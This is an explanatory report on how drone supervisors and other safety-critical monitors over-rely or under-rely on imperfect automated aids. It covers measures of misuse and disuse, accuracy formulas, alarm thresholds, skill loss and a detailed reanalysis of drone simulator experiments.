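# Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI in drone supervision and other safety-critical monitoring

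## What drone supervisors do and what inappropriate reliance means

Over-reliance and under-reliance are opposite mistakes people make with automated aids. An aid here means any automated alert, detector or adviser that helps a person monitor or decide, from a warning light to a trained AI model. Someone who over-relies on an aid follows it when it is wrong, or stops looking for the things it misses. Someone who under-relies on it ignores it, rejects it or needlessly rechecks it when it is right. The two mistakes matter most in jobs where a person watches a system for long stretches and has to act on rare events, such as supervising drones, flying an airliner or looking after hospital patients. In such jobs, a person with an imperfect aid can do worse than the same person with no aid.

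### The supervisor's job

A drone has no pilot on board, but someone on the ground or in another aircraft is still responsible for it. That person follows the flight on a map, searches the camera video for whatever the mission requires, monitors the fuel or battery, engine and radio link, and replies to messages. Autopilots now do most of the steering. Software also increasingly plans the routes and picks out possible targets in the video, which makes it conceivable for one person to supervise several aircraft.

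How many drones one person can supervise is an open question. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a study by a university alliance for the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls the person a "supervisor" rather than a pilot because the automation flies the main phases of the flight. The supervisor sets the goal and its limits, plans the mission, monitors the drones and their surroundings, notices when something degrades or fails, and makes adjustments. The team examined two cases. In the first, one supervisor in a climate-controlled room oversees up to 100 identical drones making independent deliveries. In the second, up to 11 drones of different kinds cooperate to start fires from the air along a ridgeline. The team listed 38 unexpected events and ten distractions for the delivery case alone.

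These cases were meant for computer modelling, because US rules at the time barred one person from operating several drones. There was limited experimental evidence behind them. ASSURE reviewed about 100 papers and found no field study with aircraft flying the kind of mission operators have in mind. The experiments used groups of two to twenty vehicles, and most participants had neither a drone certificate nor piloting experience.

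*Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a typical laboratory version of the job, an experiment with simulated military drones. One screen showed a map with the drones' paths and a list of events to review, and the other showed live camera views from four drones. Software agents flagged possible targets. Participants classified each one as friendly, neutral or enemy, and finally chose the safest route for a convoy. They could also take pictures themselves if they thought an agent had missed something, which meant watching four video feeds as well as the event list.

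Fighter pilots may soon supervise drones while flying their own aircraft. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports a warning about Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force's acquisition office said that operators already face a "massive cognitive load" and that connecting everything risks "drowning people in the data". Past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per fighter, and it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. Cropsey offered no measurements, so his warning is an informed judgement rather than a finding. He asked for technology that reduces the sensor data to a few intuitive decisions. Such technology would be an aid in the sense used here, and a pilot who saw only its output would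 have less information to check it against.

### Use, misuse and disuse

The standard vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people deal with automation in general. They defined *use* as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. This leaves the operator with whatever tasks the machine could not do and makes both misuse and disuse more likely.

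Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers who ignore how rare the alarming event is. Suppose an engine monitor catches 95% of real faults and wrongly sounds on 5% of healthy readings. If one reading in 1,000 comes from a failing engine, then 100,000 readings contain 100 faults, and the monitor sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for about 5,000 healthy readings, so fewer than two alarms in a hundred are real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarms is right that most are false, but will ignore the real ones too.

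### Alerts, silence and trust

An aid that raises alerts gives information in two ways, by sounding and by staying quiet, and people can respond well to one and badly to the other. *Compliance* means acting promptly when the alert sounds. *Reliance on silence* means not checking the raw data while the alert is silent. (Research papers often call this simply "reliance", which is confusing, because the same word covers dependence on an aid in general.)

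The distinction between compliance and reliance grew out of an experiment in Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students judged visual signals in a task resembling the control of a production plant, with a two-state warning indicator to help them. They adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment, especially when the display merged the warning with the data they were judging. Meyer tentatively suggested that compliance and reliance might be two dimensions of trust. Meyer's later theoretical paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, treats them as two forms of response, which is more useful because an experimenter can observe a response.

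An aid's misses and false alarms weaken different responses in the operator. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) summarises research showing that frequent misses make people check the raw data more often, so they rely less on the aid's silence, while frequent false alarms make them verify each alert before acting, so they comply less. The alert threshold a designer chooses therefore affects which habit the operator picks up, because a low threshold produces more false alarms and a high one produces more misses.

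To measure either response, an experimenter needs to know how the person behaves without help. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes one method, in which participants first work alone to show how much evidence each of them needs before calling something a target. They then work with red and green cues. The shift in that cut-off after a red cue measures compliance, and the shift after a green cue measures reliance on silence.

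Over-reliance can cause harm through two kinds of error. A supervisor who fails to act because the aid raised no alert commits an *omission error*. One who acts on wrong advice commits a *commission error*. Complacency and automation bias can lead to these errors. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants, so that its failures go unnoticed. *Automation bias* is favouring the aid's output over available information that contradicts it. Some papers use these labels differently. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire for measuring complacency, describes an omission error as failing to act on an accurate signal. Under the definitions used here, ignoring a correct alert is disuse, the opposite of over-reliance.

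Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. Beliefs about an aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the aid, and circumstances determine whether the operator acts on that intention. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Drnec and colleagues cite people who reported high trust but chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor aid because they were busy. A trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of misuse or disuse, and measuring either requires counting operators' decisions.

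### Counting misuse and disuse

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, give a clear way to do the counting. Their participants were US military personnel who searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats. An aid drew a dashed circle around anything it took for a target, and the operator clicked to accept or reject each circle. Two fractions follow:

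Misuse = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice seen

Disuse = right advice rejected ÷ right advice seen

Both fractions are ideally zero. They count only circles the operator has seen, because an operator cannot accept or reject a circle that never came into view. The fractions also measure something that attitude ratings miss. In this study, operators' trust fell during a long period awake, but misuse and disuse showed no clear change.

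Suppose a drone operator must label 100 vehicles in camera images as military or civilian. An aid suggests a label for each and is right on 80, so its reliability, the share of cases in which it is right, is 80%. The operator rejects 12 of the 80 right suggestions, which makes disuse 15%, and accepts 6 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes misuse 30%. The misuse rate is higher, but disuse causes twice as many errors because the aid is right four times as often as it is wrong. The operator ends up with 82 correct labels, a score that depends on the aid's reliability as well as on the two rates. The rates don't measure how harmful each kind of error is, so they can't establish whether the 12 errors from disuse are worse than the 6 from misuse.

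The two fractions also exclude errors made when the aid gives no advice. If the aid fails to detect a vehicle and the operator overlooks it too, the operator commits an omission error, but there was no advice to accept or reject. Measuring these errors requires separately counting the events that both the aid and the operator missed, and comparing that count with what people miss when they work alone.

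Other researchers use a different denominator, which makes percentages from different studies hard to compare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice. In 20 of them, participants answered once before seeing the advice and again afterward. The review's formulas count over-reliance only when a person abandons a correct first answer, and divide both over- and under-reliance by the number of cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

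Suppose the drone operator had also written down a first label for each vehicle, got 85 right, and disagreed with the aid on 31. Of the 6 wrong suggestions accepted, 4 overturned a correct first label, and the other 2 matched a mistake the operator had already made. Over-reliance is then 4 out of 31, or 13%, and under-reliance is 12 out of 31, or 39%. The operator's behaviour is the same as before, but under-reliance now looks like the bigger problem. Counting only disagreements has the advantage of separating following the aid from happening to agree with it. But it requires a first answer, which a supervisor responding to a live alarm seldom gives.

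### Better than what?

A score of 82 means little until something stands next to it. There are three candidates: the person alone, the aid alone, and whichever of those two does better. If the 85 correct first labels are a fair guide to how the operator performs unaided, the aid has done harm, although the pair still beats the aid's own 80. (They may not be a fair guide. Somebody who knows that advice is coming might look less carefully the first time.)

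In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" to mean that a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that they do better than either alone. They describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which one task showed only augmentation and another showed synergy. When looking for fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%, so the AI helped people but would have done better by itself. With bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%.

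For safety-critical monitoring, the first yardstick is the right one. This report calls it the "unaided baseline", meaning the performance of comparable people, or the same people, doing the task without the aid. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparison with the person alone suits work that cannot be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Supervising a military drone that may fire a weapon is an example. The aid cannot be left to run the drone by itself, so the practical choice is between a supervisor with the aid and one without it.

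Comparing aided people with an unaided baseline is a lenient test. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person whose aid is more accurate than any unaided human can pass by always agreeing with it, which raises the question of why the person is there. But failing such a lenient test is informative, because it means the group would have done better without the aid.

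### Scripted aids and trained models

Many experiments on drone supervision involve no AI model. Instead, the researchers script the "automation", deciding beforehand how often it will be wrong and on which cases. Smith and colleagues scripted their sonar aid to match the hit and false-alarm rates of systems in service, and kept its behaviour constant across sessions so that any change had to come from the operators. This control is the main advantage of a scripted aid. However, the experimenters also choose how well the aid performs alone, which is another reason not to give much weight to whether people outperform it.

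Designers of a monitoring system choose how readily its alarm sounds, though they don't choose the trained model's individual mistakes. *Federated Flight Anomaly Detection with Self-Supervised Forecasting*, a paper from October 2026, tested different alarm settings on the output of a single trained model. With separate thresholds for each data source, the detector caught 87.8% of anomalies but raised 202 false alarms an hour. Using one common threshold cut the false alarms to 66 an hour and barely changed the detection rate. Also requiring the signal to last a full second cut them to 7.5 an hour, but detection fell to 81.7% and the typical delay rose from under half a second to almost four seconds. A supervisor would experience these settings as three quite different aids.

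The effect of an aid's errors on supervisors depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work by Madhavan and others in which people lost trust in an aid that failed on easy targets, even though it handled the difficult ones perfectly. An experimenter who scripts the errors can put them anywhere, including places where a real model would seldom fail. If a trained model tends to fail on the same blurred or half-hidden objects that people find hard to identify, its mistakes will be harder to catch than scripted ones scattered at random. A scripted experiment could then make supervisors look better at catching errors than they would be at work.

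Newer studies of AI advice use real models more often than simulated ones. Raees and Papangelis counted 15 studies with actual AI and 7 with simulated AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled only experiments with generative AI. They excluded rule-based aids and "Wizard-of-Oz" set-ups, in which a person or a script stands in for the machine, so their averages are weak evidence about the older drone simulator experiments.

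## Models of when help makes an operator worse

To calculate an operator's score from misuse and disuse rates, one also needs to know how often the aid is right. In a task with two possible answers, such as labelling a vehicle military or civilian, the aid suggests one answer and the operator either accepts it or gives the other. The operator is therefore correct whenever they accept a right suggestion or reject a wrong one.

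Call the aid's reliability r, the disuse rate D and the misuse rate M. Right advice arrives in a share r of cases, and the operator accepts 1 − D of it. Wrong advice arrives in the other 1 − r, and the operator rejects 1 − M of it. Aided accuracy, A, is the sum of the two:

A = r(1 − D) + (1 − r)(1 − M)

The aid does harm when A falls below u, the accuracy of the unaided baseline.

### Harm from either mistake

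Suppose u is 0.80 and an operator working alone does equally well on the cases the aid would get right and those it would get wrong. The aid's effect is then made up of the change in the operator's performance on each kind of case.

| Reliability (r) | Disuse (D) | Misuse (M) | Change where the aid is right | Change where the aid is wrong | Aided accuracy (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.09 | −0.04 | 0.85 |
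| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.07 | −0.12 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.045 | 0 | 0.755 |

An operator who accepts 60% of wrong advice sounds careless, but with a 90% reliable aid that operator still beats the baseline by five points, because wrong advice is uncommon. If reliability drops to 70% and the operator's habits stay the same, the score falls to five points below the baseline. This is harm from over-reliance. For this operator the break-even reliability is exactly 80%. (A pooled estimate that Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, cites from earlier experiments is roughly 70%.)

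When the aid is wrong, the operator in the last row performs as well as someone working alone. The whole loss comes from under-reliance, because the operator rejects a quarter of the correct advice even though the aid is right nine times in ten.

Misuse alone can push the score below the baseline only if the aid is less accurate than the unaided person, because an operator who accepts everything (D = 0, M = 1) still scores r. Disuse can push the score below the baseline however good the aid is. With u at 0.80 and a 99% reliable aid, rejecting a little over a fifth of the right advice is enough. Even when accepting everything scores well, Raees and Papangelis count it as mere compliance rather than appropriate reliance, which requires telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

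How often somebody follows the aid is also not enough to determine A. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. They score 100% if they override it exactly where it is wrong, but 33.3% if all their overrides fall on right recommendations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two losses, one from following an aid too much or too little and the other from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. It measures both against a rational decision-maker facing the same task. Persuading operators to trust an aid more will probably lower D but raise M, unless they also get better at spotting bad advice.

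### Time, other tasks and adaptation

The formula treats D and M as fixed, but they tend to change with the adviser's reliability. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 participants each chose between two uncrewed vehicles in 120 missions. A scripted adviser recommended one of the two, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation chose the right vehicle. The adviser was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% reliable for others. Disuse was more common with the less reliable adviser, at least when it explained little of its reasoning, and misuse was more common with the more reliable one. Every group had the adviser, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have done better alone.

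This kind of adaptation can determine whether an aid does harm. If the operator whose aid drops to 70% reliability becomes warier, and misuse falls from 60% to 40%, A rises to 0.81 and the aid no longer does harm. But if the same wariness also doubles disuse to 20%, A is 0.74, slightly worse than with no adaptation.

The formula also has no term for time or for the operator's other work. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students operate a simulated surveillance drone for 100 ten-second trials. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross-hair while a scripted aid, right on 80 of the trials, announced whether four photographs contained a person. To look at the photographs, they had to leave the joystick task and wait half a second for the display to change. Between the first and last quarters of the session, the share of alerts they acted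 on without looking rose from 29% to 54%. Their tracking score rose from 156 to 202, out of a possible 250, but their detection score barely moved, so an analyst looking only at detection would miss the change. Schuler and Yang attribute the tracking gain to the extra time spent on that task, though practice with the joystick may account for some of it.

Checking an aid's output can also make overall performance worse. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid than without one. They were making the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload.

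### Sensitivity, threshold and rare failures

A single reliability figure is too coarse to describe alerts, so engineers usually use signal detection theory. For example, a monitor might measure engine vibration. Failing engines give higher readings on average than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the monitor does no better than chance. The *threshold* is the reading at which the alarm sounds. A failing engine above the threshold is a hit and one below it is a miss, while a healthy engine above it is a false alarm and one below it is a correct rejection.

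Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires greater sensitivity, through better sensors or algorithms. The table shows one monitor at three thresholds over 10,000 checks, 100 of which are of failing engines. It assumes bell-shaped distributions of equal width and a d′ of about 3.3.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
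|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | about 1,660 | 6% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| High | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% |

The middle row has the same 95% hits and 5% false alarms as the earlier engine example, but here failures are ten times as common. The share of alerts that are true follows from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of checks with a real failure, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

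Share of alerts that are true = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

When p is 0.01, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.0095 ÷ 0.059, or about 16%. The monitor's silence is far more trustworthy, because only 5 of its 9,410 quiet readings are missed failures.

Alerts from the same detector can be less likely to be true when threats are rarer. Schuler ran a drone surveillance experiment with 125 students in five groups, using the same tracking and photograph tasks. The scripted aid always caught 80% of threats and sounded on 40% of safe trials. In the group where threats appeared in half the trials, 67% of alerts were true, compared with 18% in the group where threats appeared in a tenth of the trials. Experimenters commonly make threats far more frequent than they are in real operations, so participants may learn to trust alerts that an operator at work would have good reason to doubt.

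Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when events are rare. The monitor in the middle row is right 95% of the time, but a broken monitor that never sounds would be right 99% of the time, as would an operator who never acted. The aided-accuracy formula has the same weakness, because it counts a missed engine failure the same as a needless inspection. It suits tasks like labelling vehicles, where both answers are common and the two errors are about equally serious. For rare failures, an analysis should count alerts and silences separately and give each kind of error its own weight.

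### Why operators stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed that complacency and automation bias both arise from how operators divide their attention. In their model, an operator with several tasks shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Someone monitoring an automated process then checks its gauges too rarely, and someone receiving automated advice does not properly take in data that contradict it. This habit grows stronger during a long run without failures and weakens when the operator notices a failure.

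Some of the support comes from a laboratory simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, in which a scripted aid diagnoses faults and operators also have secondary tasks. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, so the log shows what each person checked. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants in one earlier study of this kind, and 75% in another, followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those people had not opened all the readings that would have exposed the error, but a minority had.

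Manzey and colleagues concluded from their experiments that people can follow wrong advice because they check it incompletely, because they notice a contradicting reading but discount it, or because they look at the reading without taking it in. They also found that experiencing a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did.

An opposing view is that it can be sensible to check a reliable system only rarely. Gegoff and colleagues describe models of monitoring in which people weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it. If an aid has nearly always been right, another check is worth little. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) likewise describes over-reliance as often a rational trade-off.

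Schuler sets out a rule, proposed by Yang, for when checking an alert pays. It assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Checking is worthwhile when the share of true alerts lies between two limits:

Lower limit = cost of a check ÷ (value of catching a failure + cost of missing one)

Upper limit = 1 − cost of a check ÷ (value of correctly holding back + cost of acting needlessly)

The operator should ignore the alert below the lower limit and act on it at once above the upper limit. If all four values and costs are equal and the cost of a check is half of any one of them, the limits are 25% and 75%. If the cost of a check is high enough that the lower limit exceeds the upper one, the operator should never check.

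The same reasoning applies to the engine monitor in the middle row. Investigating an alert is worthwhile if the benefit of catching a failure, rather than missing it, outweighs the effort of about six checks. Checking the gauges when there is no alert is worthwhile only if that benefit outweighs the effort of about 1,900 checks. An operator who investigates every alert and otherwise seldom checks the gauges may therefore be dividing attention well. But skipping those checks can still be a mistake, because preventing a crash can easily be worth more than 1,900 of them.

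Schuler's 125 students worked under a scoring system that discouraged checking alerts. A correct detection earned at most five points, a mistake carried no penalty, and participants scored an average of 3.97 fewer tracking points on trials in which they looked at the photographs. Because they chose when to look, that difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of looking. The best strategy was never to check, to act on alerts if more than half were true, and otherwise to ignore them. Most groups moved toward it. Where 67% of alerts were true, participants acted without looking on 34% of alerts in the first quarter and 54% in the last. Where 18% were true, the figure fell from 26% to 6%. Where 46% were true, it rose from 15% to 29%, although the best strategy was to ignore the alerts.

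In the last quarter, the groups still checked between 40% and 65% of alerts on average, which was too many under the scoring rule. But they had not been told how reliable the aid was, and they may have checked some alerts to find out, a benefit not included in the scoring rule.

### Telling complacency from sensible economy

An operator can miss a failure without being complacent. Someone who glances at a gauge every ten minutes will catch only about a fifth of the faults that show for two minutes, even if ten minutes is the best interval given everything else that needs watching. To call an operator complacent, a researcher has to work out the best checking rate and then show that the operator checked less often than that.

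*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* uses a model of attention to test for complacency in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model gave mixed evidence. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, as one would expect of complacent people. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have grown as the automation kept working. The best strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify checking less in that task.

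An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by holding the workload constant and raising the penalty for a missed failure. If operators skip checks because they sensibly judge their time better spent on other work, a higher penalty should make them check more. It should make less difference if their attention has drifted away out of habit. Giving operators more to do would be a worse test because both accounts predict fewer checks, since a busy operator has less attention to spare and each check means neglecting more of their other work.

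Schuler describes four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, which Manzey published with other collaborators in 2014. When participants could not verify alarms and few alarms were true, they left many unanswered. They left far fewer unanswered when they had a way to verify them, even when verification was made more laborious. But a heavier second task led people to ignore alarms again. Competition from other work seems to have mattered more than the effort of checking, which fits the attention model somewhat better, although neglecting the second task is also a drawback of checking.

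Errors made after a check distinguish the models most clearly. An operator who has opened the right reading has already done most of the work of checking, so someone sensibly saving effort would then use what it shows. Accepting wrong advice with the contradicting number on the screen is therefore hard to explain as saving effort. The click log from the life-support simulation cannot establish whether the operator looked at the number, so eye-tracking data from drone simulators are a valuable further test. On the present evidence, saving effort can account for much of the decline in checking, but not for operators looking at a reading without taking it in.

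### Monitoring and the loss of skill

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks. These include watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder, even for an attentive operator. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck.

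Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to Mackworth in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The usual solution is an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not closely monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making the operator write a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

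Bainbridge calls checking a computer's decisions an "impossible task" for the operator if the computer was installed because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, perhaps in the same situations where human judgement was thought inadequate.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before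 their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Automation tends to hand over control when something unusual has gone wrong, so an operator who is out of practice has to take over when the task needs more skill than average.

Bainbridge's argument means that u in the formula isn't constant. Suppose operators score 0.80 alone when an aid arrives, and after two years of using it they would score only 0.70 without it. If they now score 0.75 with the aid, they do 0.05 better than they would without it, but 0.05 worse than they did before it arrived. M may also rise, because spotting wrong advice takes the same knowledge as doing the task alone. An experiment that lasts an hour or two can't detect these changes.

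Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) extends this worry to university mathematics, where students may check AI-written proofs without ever having learned to construct their own. The paper argues that students must first develop the mathematical resources needed to validate a proof, and that the competence to oversee AI is the one AI-assisted study is least likely to build. This is an argument by analogy, and the paper does not measure skill loss in people who supervise machines.

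As remedies, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or giving them regular practice in a simulator. Simulators can't include faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for those faults has to teach general ways of solving problems. This training matters most where the automation works so well that operators hardly ever need to step in.

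## Drone simulator experiments with an unaided control group

In the early and mid-2000s, researchers at the University of Illinois ran several experiments that compared people using imperfect aids with an unaided group. Most used versions of the same drone simulator. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports the most detailed experiment. Student pilots flew a simulated drone, also called a UAV or unmanned air vehicle, while the experimenters tracked their eyes. The aid was a scripted sound alert.

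### Four groups on one simulator

The 39 pilots each flew one practice leg and nine that counted. Their main job was to fly to a set of coordinates, circle the target there, work the camera and answer a question, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. Along the way they searched the camera image for small, camouflaged targets on the ground. They also watched gauges showing the health of the drone's systems.

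Ten system failures occurred during the session, with at most two per leg. Each lasted 30 seconds, and if the pilot had not reported it by then, the screen flashed red, an alarm sounded and the failure counted as missed. Some failures occurred in quiet periods, when the pilot was only steering, and others in busy periods, when the pilot was inspecting a target.

One group watched the gauges without help, and a second had an aid that announced every failure. The third had a *false-alarm-prone* aid, set to sound easily, which raised three false alarms and missed one failure. The fourth had a *miss-prone* aid, set to sound rarely, which missed three failures and raised one false alarm. Wickens and colleagues call both of these aids 60% reliable, apparently by comparing each aid's four errors with the ten failures. That calculation leaves out the long stretches when the aid was correctly silent.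 The pilots knew whether their aid was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of error would be more common, but not how often it would be wrong.

| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Failures detected, quiet periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
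| Response time, quiet periods | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Ground targets found, quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Looking time on camera image, quiet periods | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Looking time on gauges, quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before first look at gauges, busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

In busy periods, pilots with either faulty aid detected far fewer failures than pilots with no aid. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid detected fewer than half, and took about twice as long to respond as the unaided group. Performance on the main job, steering and reporting on the main targets, was much the same in every group. The pilots seem to have put the task they had been told mattered most ahead of the others.

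### Where the pilots looked

Meyer distinguishes complying with an aid's alarms from relying on its silence. This distinction implies that the two faulty aids should disturb attention in different ways, and the eye-tracking data mostly support this prediction.

The miss-prone aid changed what pilots did when no alert was sounding. They knew that a failure might come without an alert, so they spent 18.6% of their looking time on the gauges, even more than pilots with no aid. They took much of that time from the camera image, which showed the ground targets, and they found the fewest targets of any group. But when an alert did sound, they looked at the gauges within about four seconds, as fast as pilots with the perfect aid.

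Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid looked at the camera image for almost as long as those with the perfect aid, but in busy periods they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert. On average, they responded 18.5 seconds later than the perfect-aid group. Their slower first look at the gauges accounts for 11.5 seconds of that delay, and Wickens and colleagues attribute the remaining seven or so to pilots studying the gauges to make sure the alert was real.

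The results for the false-alarm-prone aid do not fit this division. The aid caught nine out of ten failures, so pilots could nearly always safely assume that no alert meant no failure. But they looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, and no less than pilots with no aid. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made them suspicious of the whole system.

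The percentages of looking time in each group add up to between 104% and 111%, so they are better for comparing groups than as exact shares. The unaided pilots reportedly first looked at the gauges an average of 19 seconds after a failure, but they responded after an average of 11.5 seconds. The two averages must cover different sets of failures, unless the pilots were noticing failures in their peripheral vision.

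### How firm the losses are

Each pilot faced only ten failures, divided between quiet and busy periods, so one missed failure changes a pilot's percentage score considerably. The groups were also small. Thirty-nine pilots took part, but the published statistics imply that the main analyses included only 30, or seven or eight per group, and that the analysis of first looks included 33. The paper does not explain why these numbers differ.

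The paper reports no separate test of either faulty aid against the unaided group on detection or response time, although this comparison matters most for judging harm. It does report that the effect of a busy period differed between the four groups, with less than a 1% probability of so large a difference arising by chance if the aids made no difference. It also compares the two faulty aids with each other and finds the false-alarm-prone one worse on both measures. Harm is the most likely explanation for a fall as large as 92% to 42%, but the perfect aid could account for much of the overall difference between the four groups. The evidence that detection differed between the two faulty aids is also weaker than it looks, because the p-value of 0.04 matches a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

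Eye movements were tested directly against those of the unaided group. Pilots with the perfect aid looked less at the gauges and more at the camera image. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked more at the gauges (again on what seems to be a one-sided test), but the drop in the time they spent looking at the camera image was not statistically significant.

The drop in ground target detection is the weakest finding. Detection fell from 89% with no aid to 61% with the miss-prone aid, but differences of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the differences in speed were even less certain. Pilots with the perfect aid had the most time to look for ground targets, yet they found slightly fewer than pilots with no aid, most likely because of random variation.

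In quiet periods nobody missed a failure, and even the faulty aids cut response times by more than half. The alerts were useful when the pilot had attention to spare, but the same alerts were associated with poor detection in busy periods. Someone who tested these aids only under light load would have recommended them, at least for watching the gauges.

### Disuse, or the aid's own misses?

People using a faulty aid could score low on detection because they ignore its correct alerts or because they over-rely on it and assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, and these two problems need different remedies.

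The false-alarm-prone aid missed only one failure in the whole session, so its misses can explain very few of the failures that pilots didn't report. If five of the ten failures fell in busy periods and the missed one was among them, the aid still announced four of those five, or 80%, but the pilots reported 42%. About two in five of the failures in busy periods would then have come with an alert and gone unreported within the 30-second limit. This pattern of disuse would arise if pilots were slow to look and double-checked before reporting.

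But disuse alone does not explain why these pilots fell below the baseline. Someone who ignored every alert and watched the gauges as an unaided pilot does would have caught 92%. To fall to 42%, the pilots must also have stopped watching for themselves in busy periods, or the alerts must have interfered in some other way. They may have come to treat the alert as their cue to check, and then put off acting on it. The experiment can't confirm this, because looking times were reported only for quiet periods.

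The same baseline helps to interpret the results for the miss-prone aid. The aid missed three failures, and if all three fell in busy periods, it alerted pilots to only two in five of the failures in those periods. The pilots' 58% detection rate would then mean that they caught nearly every failure the aid flagged and about a third of those it missed. That fits how quickly they looked after an alert. If the aid's misses were spread more evenly, the pilots must also have failed to report some flagged failures, which is harder to reconcile with their quick response to alerts.

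Unaided pilots caught 92% without any alerts, so an aid's miss does harm only if the pilot was counting on the alert. The pilots with the miss-prone aid watched the gauges more than any other group in quiet periods, which made them look the most distrustful, but they probably watched too little when they were busy. If so, most of their loss came from over-reliance, because they took the aid's silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

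### The companion experiments

Dixon and Wickens published two related experiments in 2006, with 32 and 24 participants. The experiments appear to be the same work as two earlier technical reports, which McCarley and Wickens summarise in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*. Participants again flew one drone to its targets while searching the ground and watching gauges, and the aids were again scripted.

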